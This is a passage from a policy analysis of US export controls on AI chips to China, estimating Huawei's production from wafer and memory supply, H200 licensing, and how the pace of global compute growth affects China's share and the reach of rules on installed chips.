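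The controls may also have reduced Chinese spending. According to ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*, Chinese companies had neglected the H20 until the success of the AI developer DeepSeek set off a rush for it. Tencent alone then ordered 100,000 to 200,000. Chinese companies might have spent more in early 2024 if better chips than the H20 had been available.

Stockpiling probably explains some of the sharp drop at the end of 2023, after which China's share of spending recovered. It doesn't explain why China's share of computing power stayed low for the next two years. It also can't explain a fall in China's share of the stock, since the stock still includes chips bought early.

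Chinese companies have less money for AI than American ones. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that five American companies will make about $764 billion in capital expenditures in 2026 and four Chinese companies $102 billion, or 12% of the combined total. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also finds that Chinese investment trails American investment, and it names export controls as a limit on the computing power available to Chinese developers. The effects of export controls and of having less money are hard to separate, because a company that can't buy the chips it wants will also spend less and sell less.

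Even so, weak demand was probably not the main limit, since buyers paid well above the normal price for smuggled chips. As a rough guess, China would have received between 10% and 17% of new computing power without controls. The lower figure is in line with its companies' spending, and the higher one is the share it was getting just before October 2023. It actually received about 8% in 2025, including smuggled chips, so the controls may have reduced its new computing power by anything from a fifth to half. If smuggling was near the top of Epoch AI's range, the reduction was much smaller and may have been close to zero.

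Chinese chips also replaced some of the lost Nvidia sales. Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market for AI computing power before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In the first nine months of 2025, Huawei delivered five times as much computing power as Nvidia delivered through official H20 sales. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links stronger controls to faster Chinese chip development, although the Chinese government had its own reasons to support domestic chips.

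Nvidia made almost no official sales in China after July 2025, but this is poor evidence about the effect of American controls because Beijing was by then restricting H20 imports itself.

### The H200 licences

The January 2026 rule would let much better chips into China. An H200 counts as 1 H100e, nearly seven times as much as an H20. The rule limits exports of a chip to half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) estimates that this limit would allow exports of between 787,000 and one million H200s.

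One million H200s would exceed the combined total of the chips Nvidia made for China and those Huawei delivered in 2025, about 608,000 H100e. They would add about 2 percentage points to China's share if the world's stock reached 52 million H100e at the end of 2026. The Institute for Progress estimates that one million H200s is about four times what China could manufacture in 2026. That implies domestic output of only about 250,000 H100e, less than half of what Epoch AI attributes to Huawei in 2025, though Huawei's chips probably included some with imported parts.

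The sales would add to China's total only if they didn't displace Chinese chips. The Institute for Progress argues that they wouldn't displace many, because Huawei can't make enough to meet domestic demand. But the sales could reduce supply in the United States. Exporters have to certify that this won't happen, but making H200s uses memory, packaging and factory capacity that could go to newer chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that making 100,000 more H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, so that American customers would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. Selling chips that Nvidia already had in stock, about 700,000 in late 2025, would reduce American supply only if American customers would have bought them at the same price.

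Far fewer H200s seem to have reached China than the rule allows. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million by January 2026. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, in February the State Department was holding up exports by pressing for tighter rules and a national security review, while Beijing was considering requiring buyers to buy a quota of domestic chips with each order.

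Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing's approval. In mid-March, its chief executive said production would restart. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing made official exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent during the year, but this doesn't show that any chips were delivered. A reader claimed in an undated comment on an Asia Society page that the ten approved Chinese firms had received none because Beijing had told them to wait. The comment is weak evidence, though it fits the delays on both sides.

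Chinese companies also tried to get H200s for their own data centres abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million of them in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a US House of Representatives disclosure described by ChinaTalk. Approval would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies used outside China, but BIS returned all the applications without acting on them.

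## How much Chinese chip output would reverse the conclusion

China's share of AI computing power moves towards its share of new chips, so fast growth in chip supply helps a denial control only while Chinese factories make few of the new chips. Huawei, China's largest chip designer, supplied about 4% of new computing power in 2025. China's share of computing power would start to rise if Chinese output grew fast enough to push its share of new chips above that level.

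### From wafers to finished chips

Chinese companies don't publish their output of AI chips, so analysts estimate it from what the factories use. They start with wafer starts, the number of silicon wafers a foundry begins to process each month. They multiply this by the number of dies (separate pieces of silicon) that fit on a wafer and by the yield, the fraction of dies that work. A packaging plant then joins the dies to memory, and some of the packages fail. Every chip needs dies, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of these limits total output.

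SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes most of the dies that do the arithmetic. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis study, puts SMIC's capacity for chips of the 7-nanometre class or finer at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. About 143 such dies fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. In one illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, 35% of the larger Ascend dies would work, which is 50 per wafer, or enough for 25 chips. If a fifth of those chips then fail in packaging, each wafer provides 20 finished chips. A million chips a year would take about 4,100 wafers a month, or 7% of SMIC's advanced capacity.

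The older 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and on the same assumptions a wafer would provide fewer than six of them. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the 950's dies smaller to improve yield.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei, in addition to its supply from SMIC, obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. They expected this stockpile to run out by mid-2026, by which time SMIC would have enough capacity to replace it.

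### Memory sets the total

China has far less high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than it has logic dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that it acquired 13 million stacks of HBM from abroad, mostly from Samsung. About 7 million of these arrived in the month between when the United States announced HBM controls in December 2024 and when it began enforcing them. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million chips if none failed in packaging.

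Epoch AI estimates how much of this memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 GB | 208 million GB |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 166 million GB |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including failed packages | 122 million GB |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 45 million GB |
| 910Cs this could supply, at 128 GB each and 80% packaging yield | 280,000 |

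Memory smuggled in 2025 adds 150,000 910Cs, for a total of 430,000. Epoch AI combines these with three other groups of chips to get Huawei's 2026 output. In the last column, a 910C is equal to 0.77 H100e, as before, and a 950 to 0.5.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory (LPDDR), probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
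| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The total is 1.5 million chips with the computing power of about 870,000 H100e, close to the 880,000 that Epoch AI reports. More than two fifths of that computing power depends on foreign HBM, and the stockpiled HBM can be used only once.

The estimate for Chinese HBM is sensitive to timing. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was putting 5,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2025 and was due to reach 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and assumes five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Together, these assumptions reduce the estimated 2026 output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four, from nearly a million chips to 240,000.

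### How far the estimates differ

Patel and colleagues think the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025 is far too low. They count 805,000 for 2025 and 507,000 for 2024. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an earlier paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected 1.9 million for the two years together, about 45% more than their total of 1.3 million.

Estimates for 2026 differ more. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and they thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading models. Huawei has since designed the 950PR around slower memory and intends it for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the prompt and memory speed matters less. The 950PR makes up half of Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips and accounts for much of the difference between the two forecasts.

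Huawei's revenue doesn't settle the matter. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion. For 800,000 chips, that is about $9,400 each, less than half the $20,000 price used earlier for a 910C. *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum, gives $4.73 billion for the last quarter of 2025 alone. Sales revenue may also leave out chips that Huawei keeps for its own data centres.

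The comparison with Nvidia is less sensitive to these differences. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026 with 23 million H100e of computing power, so Huawei's output would be 3.8% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within the range of uncertainty. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written by McGuire and published by the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but still found that its computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026.

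### Other designers and companies' plans

Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also making more of their own AI chips. As long as HBM limits production, this mostly divides the HBM supply among more companies. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as the others take more. It also estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI computing output, which implies roughly 1.1 million H100e from all Chinese designers in 2026.

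The companies' own plans are more ambitious. SMIC aims to raise its output of 7- and 5-nanometre wafers fivefold within two years, to 100,000 a month, and to reach 500,000 by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei is adding two factories of its own. ServerNews reports that Huawei has brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027.

More wafers won't produce many more AI chips unless the memory supply grows too. Huawei is building a cluster of 256,000 Ascend cards and hopes to connect a million eventually, according to *Huawei замахнулась на ИИ-кластеры в пять раз крупнее Colossus Илона Маска*. If the cards are all 950DTs, the first cluster would take four fifths of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. It would have about 130,000 H100e of computing power. The American data centre Colossus 1 already had 200,000 in February 2025, according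 to Epoch AI.

### What satellite images show

Data centres provide a partial check on production estimates, since chips in use need buildings and cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and an estimated 81,000 H100e. According to Epoch AI, this is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 would therefore have almost 1.2 million H100e, slightly more than all Chinese designers are likely to make in 2026.

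Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the researchers counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to infer the electrical power. They estimated a capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of which were operating. The estimate is plausible because the site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230.

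The researchers then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, so the number of chips partly depends on the production estimates. It still counts somewhat against the Commerce Department's figure, because this one site would contain more than half of the 200,000 chips Huawei supposedly made in all of 2025.

Horinger grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI projects only 141,000 by early 2028, because just one building was under construction beyond those operating or nearly finished. The record for the world's largest AI data centre doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, Horinger will fall from 7% of the largest site's size in August 2026 to about 2% in early 2028.

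One site isn't enough to judge how fast China is building. Huawei's sister site at Wuhu should reach about 151,000 H100e by the end of 2027, according to Xataka, and unconfirmed reports say Horinger could expand to 50 buildings. However, China has plenty of electricity, so a shortage of chips is the more likely reason Horinger is small.

### The share of new chips that would reverse the trend

China's share of the stock of installed chips stops falling when its share of new chips matches it. By the customs count, China has about 10% of the stock. If world capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in 2026, from 20 million to 52 million H100e, chipmakers delivered about 32 million H100e. Chinese factories made about 3.4% of that. Smuggled chips supplied nearly 4% of new computing power in 2025. If they still supply that share, Chinese factories would have to supply about 6% to keep China's share of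 the stock at 10%.

The country formula can be solved for u, the share of new chips needed for the country's share of the stock to reach a target s after T years:

u = (s − s0·g^(−T)) / (1 − g^(−T))

The table applies this to the three years after 2026, starting from 5.2 million H100e in China out of 52 million and assuming no chips are retired. The last column gives the factor by which Chinese output would have to grow each year, starting from 1.1 million H100e in 2026, if China got no chips from abroad.

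| World growth factor (g) | China's share after three years | Share of new chips needed | Amount needed over three years | Yearly growth factor of Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10% | 10% | 76 million H100e | 3.7 |
| 2.5 | 20% | 21% | 157 million | 4.9 |
| 2.5 | 30% | 31% | 239 million | 5.6 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 10% | 12 million | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 24% | 30 million | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 38% | 47 million | 3.1 |

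When the world's stock grows more slowly, China needs a larger share of new chips to reach 20% or 30%, because old chips make up more of the total. But it needs far fewer chips. At a growth factor of 1.5, it could reach 20% with a fifth of the computing power it would need at 2.5.

Chinese output has to grow faster than the world's to reverse the trend. If it grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would reach about 17 million H100e in the third year, sixteen times the 2026 level. China's share would still fall from 10% to about 4% if the world's stock also grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, but it would rise to 18% if the world's stock grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year.

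Recent growth is well below what would reverse the conclusion. Huawei's output rose from about 530,000 H100e in 2025 to 880,000 in 2026, or 1.7 times, while world deliveries grew about 2.4 times. The number of Huawei chips nearly doubled, but much of the increase came from the 950, which is equivalent to fewer H100e per chip than the 910C.

### What Chinese factories could make by 2030

Epoch AI forecasts that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. This is eight times what Chinese HBM can support in 2026, but only slightly more than Huawei's total 2026 output, which also relies on a stockpile of foreign HBM that will be gone by 2028. The forecast leaves out slower memory, which Huawei could keep using.

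The Institute for Progress forecast of 8.8 million H100e for China in 2027 is roughly consistent with this. According to ServerNews, about 65% of that would be in American-designed chips, leaving 3.1 million in other chips. China had made about 0.9 million by the end of 2025 and should add 1.1 million in 2026. That leaves about 1.1 million for 2027, so output would hardly grow from 2026.

Even large-scale memory smuggling would not raise Chinese chip output enough to reverse the conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, Huawei's output would reach 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's.

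The main constraint on Chinese output is likely to shift from memory supply toward computing power per gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it can produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times as CXMT expands, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to widen to 9 times, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much.

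The second gap results largely from controls on lithography. SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses an older type and exposes each layer several times. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. CSIS cited reports that Huawei was testing its own extreme ultraviolet machine and aimed for 5-nanometre production by 2026. By September 2026, SMIC's best process was still in the 7-nanometre class, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

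Huawei plans to get around the limit by stacking two layers of logic, but its first AI chip made this way is not due until 2030. Nvidia plans to stack its own, denser dies in 2028.

In an optimistic scenario, China would start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, with 30% of them for HBM. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. If the world's stock had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2026, Huawei's output would be at most 1.5% of new computing power. If the stock had grown by a factor of 1.5 a year, the share would be 14 to 21%, enough to raise China's share of the stock. A reversal by 2030 therefore depends at least as much on slower growth elsewhere as on Chinese factories.

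Futurum is more optimistic and expects China to become self-sufficient in the latest generation of HBM by 2028. This would largely remove the memory limit but not the disadvantage in lithography.

### Do controls speed up Chinese production?

Critics argue that export controls give Chinese companies a protected market. When Nvidia can't sell to China, its former customers buy Chinese chips, and their money and experience help Chinese designers improve.

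Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips and software and gave Huawei early access that it didn't offer Nvidia. According to ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative* (2026), DeepSeek switched to Huawei hardware because of the lack of new Nvidia and AMD chips.

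More customers may also improve Huawei's software, which has been a serious weakness. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. Epoch AI thinks the software could plausibly become competitive if Chinese developers keep finding faults that Huawei can fix, although these developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

The production figures don't support a Huawei executive's claim, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the American restrictions.

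The main reply is that demand doesn't limit Chinese output. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's planned 750,000 950PR chips would not meet customer demand and that their price had risen by about 20%. When factories can't get enough memory, extra orders mostly raise prices. Higher prices help pay for new factories, but these take years to build.

Beijing would support its chipmakers even without American controls. The Institute for Progress expects it to keep up demand for domestic chips through procurement rules and restrictions on foreign chips, whatever the United States does. Hugging Face notes that China's efforts to make its own chips began years before the current AI boom. But the timing of Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment suggests that controls made the effort more urgent. That spending rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues.

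The argument depends on treating two types of control as the same. A ban on selling finished chips to China increases demand for Chinese ones, while a ban on selling memory or equipment limits how many chips Chinese companies can make. The United States has imposed both, so Chinese chipmakers now have more customers than they can supply.

Patel and colleagues estimated that if Huawei could have bought enough HBM for all its logic dies, it would have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. That is almost 4 million H100e, or 12% of the year's new computing power, enough to stop China's share from falling. The estimate may be too high, because with the yields assumed earlier, all of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 would make about 4 million 910Cs, and SMIC has other customers. But even 4 million would bring China to about 10% of new computing power, so the HBM controls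 may have kept China from reaching the threshold.

China's negotiators also seem to consider memory important. In trade talks in 2025, they asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but did not ask it to restore access to TSMC or lithography machines.

### Controls on equipment and memory

Controls on equipment and memory affect China's share of new chips, which is the term in the formula that matters most over several years. A ban on finished chips can reduce imports to zero but doesn't limit Chinese production. If Chinese output became large, a chip ban would have almost no effect, while an equipment control would still have some.

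Equipment controls are also weakened by what buyers already own. A lithography machine keeps making new chips every year, whereas installed chips matter less as newer ones arrive. A foundry that equips its factory before a rule takes effect can therefore keep adding to the stock of chips for as long as it can maintain the machines.

Patel and colleagues report that the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and CXMT stockpiled equipment because the United States signals its controls in advance, and because Japan and the Netherlands often adopt matching rules six months later or not at all. ASML could still sell China a lithography machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips.

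The controls on HBM production also have gaps. As of September 2025, the United States had not put CXMT on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. CXMT could also buy equipment for connecting stacked memory from Japanese suppliers. According to Epoch AI, the controls also don't cover most of the machines for bonding dies, which Huawei needs for its stacked chips.

A stockpile of memory weakens a control less than a stockpile of machines, because each stack can be used in only one chip. But it can still be very large. The 7 million stacks that China bought in a single month could supply 910Cs equal to about 670,000 H100e before packaging losses, slightly more than the median estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. An HBM control that took effect without warning would have denied China about as much computing power as stopping all of that smuggling.

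HBM controls are probably the most effective until about 2028. After that, Chinese memory makers should supply much more of the memory Huawei needs, if they can still get the equipment. Lithography controls should stay effective longer, because China seems further from replacing those machines, and Nvidia's advantage in computing power per chip grows with each generation. CSIS warns against assuming that China will follow TSMC's path, since China could find a different way to make chips or develop algorithms that need fewer of them.

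Equipment controls also give Chinese toolmakers a protected market. According to Patel and colleagues, SiCarrier, which Huawei created to copy foreign machines, recently raised $2.8 billion. Another Chinese firm, Naura, presented its own bonding machine in March 2026. If such companies succeed, the argument that controls spur domestic industry will be stronger for equipment than it has so far been for chips.

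## What slower growth in computing power would change

China's factories could raise the country's share of AI compute by 2030 only if the rest of the world bought far fewer chips than it would on current trends. Slower growth would also weaken rules unrelated to China, because installed chips lose importance only when makers deliver many new ones. The size of the effect depends on whether sales keep rising but by less each year, stay level, or fall.

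### Slower, flat and falling sales

If the stock is 1 on the day a rule starts and grew by a factor of 2.5 over the previous year, it was 0.4 a year earlier, and makers sold the other 0.6 during that year. The real market is close to this. If makers deliver 32 million H100e in 2026 and the stock reaches 52 million, as the earlier extrapolation suggests, the year's sales would be 0.62 of the stock.

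The table shows how quickly new chips take over in five cases. It assumes that nobody retires any chips and, except in the first row, that makers spread their deliveries evenly over each year.

| Sales after the rule starts | New share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Time until half is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow by a factor of 2.5 a year | 60% | 84% | 97% | 9 months |
| Grow by a factor of 1.5 a year | 47% | 69% | 88% | 13 months |
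| Stay at 0.6 | 38% | 55% | 71% | 20 months |
| Halve once, then stay at 0.3 | 23% | 38% | 55% | 3.3 years |
| Halve every year | 23% | 31% | 36% | never |

With flat sales, chipmakers need 1/0.6 years, or 20 months, to match the old stock. The stock still grows by 60% in the first year, but only by 21% in the fourth, because chipmakers add the same amount each year, 0.6 times the original stock, to a larger total.

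A single year of weak sales matters less than a lasting decline. If sales halve every year, future deliveries total at most 0.6 times the installed stock (0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 and so on), so the old chips stay in the majority for as long as they work. If sales fall by only a quarter each year, new chips still reach half of the total in just under three years. These estimates for falling sales may be slightly too pessimistic, because owners would also switch off some old chips if demand collapsed.

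Flat spending on AI chips would slow growth less than flat sales of computing power would. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement in the chips' cost-effectiveness at about 30% a year. At that rate, a constant budget buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year, and new chips reach half of the stock in 15 months. Spending would have to fall by 23% a year to keep annual sales of computing power constant, and by more than 60% in one year to halve them.

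### The cost of starting late

If a rule starts before a slowdown, it already covers most of the stock by the time sales level off. The next table assumes the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 a year until it reaches 1, and that sales then stay at 0.6 a year.

| When the rule starts | Exempt stock | New share two years later | Time until half is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before sales level off | 0.16 | 84% | 9 months |
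| One year before | 0.4 | 75% | 9 months |
| When sales level off | 1 | 55% | 20 months |
| Two years after | 2.2 | 35% | 3.7 years |
| Four years after | 3.4 | 26% | 5.7 years |

In the last row, four years of flat production have added 2.4 to the original stock of 1, bringing it to 3.4. At 0.6 a year, makers then need about 5.7 years to match that stock, more than seven times as long as when a rule starts during fast growth.

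A slowdown does little to weaken the rule that started two years early. Exempt chips make up only 16% of the stock by the time growth slows, and their share keeps falling as long as makers sell anything and owners don't scrap new chips faster than old ones. Even if sales stopped, the rule would cover 84% of the stock.

Delaying a rule exempts more chips. While growth is fast, the share of installed chips under the rule recovers within a year or two, but after a slowdown this takes much longer. A government that waits to see whether a rule is needed is therefore relying on sales to keep growing after it acts. Chip security features carry the same risk because they take years to develop, and growth could slow before the first protected chip is sold.

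### Forecasts and results so far

The most detailed public forecast of total computing power accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the total to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He got this rate by multiplying yearly growth of 1.35 times in the performance of a given area of chip by 1.65 times in the area that factories produce.

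Dean's forecast has been close so far, but a little low. He expected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold 20 million by then, though perhaps only 12 to 16 million were already running. The stock also grew faster in 2025 than he expected. He forecast that it would double from 8.5 million at the end of 2024, but sales records show only about 7 million at that point, so it roughly tripled.

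He forecast 40 million H100e for the end of 2026, compared with the 52 million that Epoch AI's latest growth rate implies. Starting from 52 million, the stock would reach 100 million at the end of 2027 if makers delivered 48 million H100e that year, 1.5 times as many as in 2026. If sales stayed flat, it would reach 84 million.

A forecast that has held for 20 months says little about 2028 and later, and Dean himself expected a slowdown then.

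### Whether spending can keep growing

Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, buy most of the chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, describes this as nearly three times the level of two years before. They had spent over $515 billion by September, which leaves at most $225 billion for the fourth quarter. Spending may therefore barely rise between the third and fourth quarters, although it would still be far above its 2025 level.

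The argument for a slowdown begins with cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at these four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%, and correctly projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion, the first shortfall in records going back to 2011. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter, earlier than Epoch AI's trend had implied. The companies freed up cash by cutting share buybacks by 83%, but they can't repeat a cut of that size because only $13.6 billion of buybacks are left.

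Lenders and new shareholders now have to finance more of the growth, and they don't treat every company alike. The Israeli newspaper Globes reports that investors placed orders of about $115 billion for a $25 billion Microsoft bond. At about the same time, the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for Meta to negative and predicted a cash deficit of $71 billion in 2027. Smaller cloud companies have less cash to fall back on. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three of them, called capital, rather than computing power, the primary bottleneck. It cited an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion.

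Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to limit growth in computing power in the near term. It cites Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors have since lent almost that much. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and $15.2 billion pays for five data centres.

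Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the TPU loans if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise, at 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% on most of the supported debt. Broadcom and its partners want to finance over 20 gigawatts this way by 2028, which would take close to $700 billion at the first deal's price.

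This is good evidence that lenders were willing to lend in 2026, but weaker evidence about a downturn, because the guarantors are also the sellers. Nvidia has taken on similar risks, including $105 billion of credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If AI companies stopped paying, the suppliers would lose sales and owe money on their guarantees at the same time. Supplier support probably makes a slowdown less likely in the next year or two, but more severe if it happens.

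Nvidia expects no slowdown in 2027. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110% on a year earlier, and expects total revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year, which runs to January 2028. If buyers got 30% more computing power per dollar, the total computing power sold would grow by a factor of about 2.3. The increase could be smaller, because Nvidia plans to raise prices to cover higher component costs.

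Analysts expect spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $777 billion for 2026, about $1.1 trillion for 2027, and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year from then through 2030. If chips improve by 30% a year and take a constant share of the budget, the stock of computing power would grow by a factor of 2.1 in 2027, 1.7 in 2028, and 1.5 in both 2029 and 2030. A rule that starts at the beginning of 2027 would then cover 52% of the stock after one year and 73% after two. The same rule starting in 2029 would cover 34% and 55%.

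This consensus deserves some doubt, because analysts' forecasts have been far too low before. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts raised their forecast for AI spending in 2026 from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Total capital expenditure is also an imperfect guide to chip purchases. In Vanguard's series, it fell slightly in 2023, even though sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold that year.

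The present growth rate can't last very long without an economic transformation. Epoch AI puts all AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Three more years of 70% growth would bring it to $4.9 trillion, or nearly 5% of today's world output. Epoch AI says that rapid growth after 2026 isn't guaranteed, but that flat spending can still enlarge the stock of chips for years.

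### Memory, factories and power

Nvidia says demand for its products still exceeds supply, so the immediate limits are physical. Dean thought that two of them, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, would hold growth in chip production to a factor of 1.65 a year until 2027. He assumed that memory makers would double their raw capacity each year, but that the difficulty of making taller memory stacks would offset part of the gain.

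Memory is scarce enough to affect prices. The broker Jefferies, quoted in *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026), says the three remaining global suppliers have unprecedented pricing power. Nvidia is buying years ahead. According to Tom's Hardware, its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly through multiyear memory contracts. Nvidia expects to fulfil $203 billion of these commitments in the financial year to January 2028 and $92 billion in the year after. It can still sign more contracts for that later year, so the lower figure doesn't show that it expects to buy less.

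In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines, so the supply of silicon wafers did not limit their production. Dean estimated that this share could approach 40% by 2027, after which AI chip production could no longer grow by taking capacity from phones and computers. He expected chip production to then grow more slowly, by a factor of about 1.25 a year. With his factor of 1.35 for better chips, the computing power sold would still grow by a factor of 1.7 a year, and new chips would make up half of the stock in about 12 months. TSMC is trying to raise the limit. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that the company planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, while customers were still asking for more.

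The world's AI chips draw tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, and Dean expected them to need 62 gigawatts at the end of 2027. Electricity has not yet stopped the largest sites from growing. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record computing capacity every seven. This implies that computing power per watt at these sites rises by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so their electricity supply can grow more slowly than their computing power.

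Some projects are still late. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries", according to Fitzgerald. Anthropic spread its five data centres across several developers, partly to get sites that already had permits and a large grid connection. Such sites are scarce, and once these are taken, a company that needs more will probably have to wait.

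Owners who run short of money can keep running their old chips, but owners who run short of power can add new chips only by switching old ones off or selling them to someone with spare power. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, they supply half of the computing power when they use a third of the available electricity. A power limit therefore slows the growth of total computing power more than it slows the shift from old chips to new.

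Limits on memory, wafers and power mostly keep sales from growing faster. They don't make sales fall unless a war or an accident closes factories. A fall would more likely follow from lenders and customers losing confidence. For 2027, fast growth seems most likely, given Nvidia's orders and the hyperscalers' plans. From 2028, growth by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year seems more likely than 2.5, and new chips would then still provide more computing power than the installed ones within about 13 months. Sales could also fall, and a late rule would achieve least in that case.

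### A production cap slows growth on purpose

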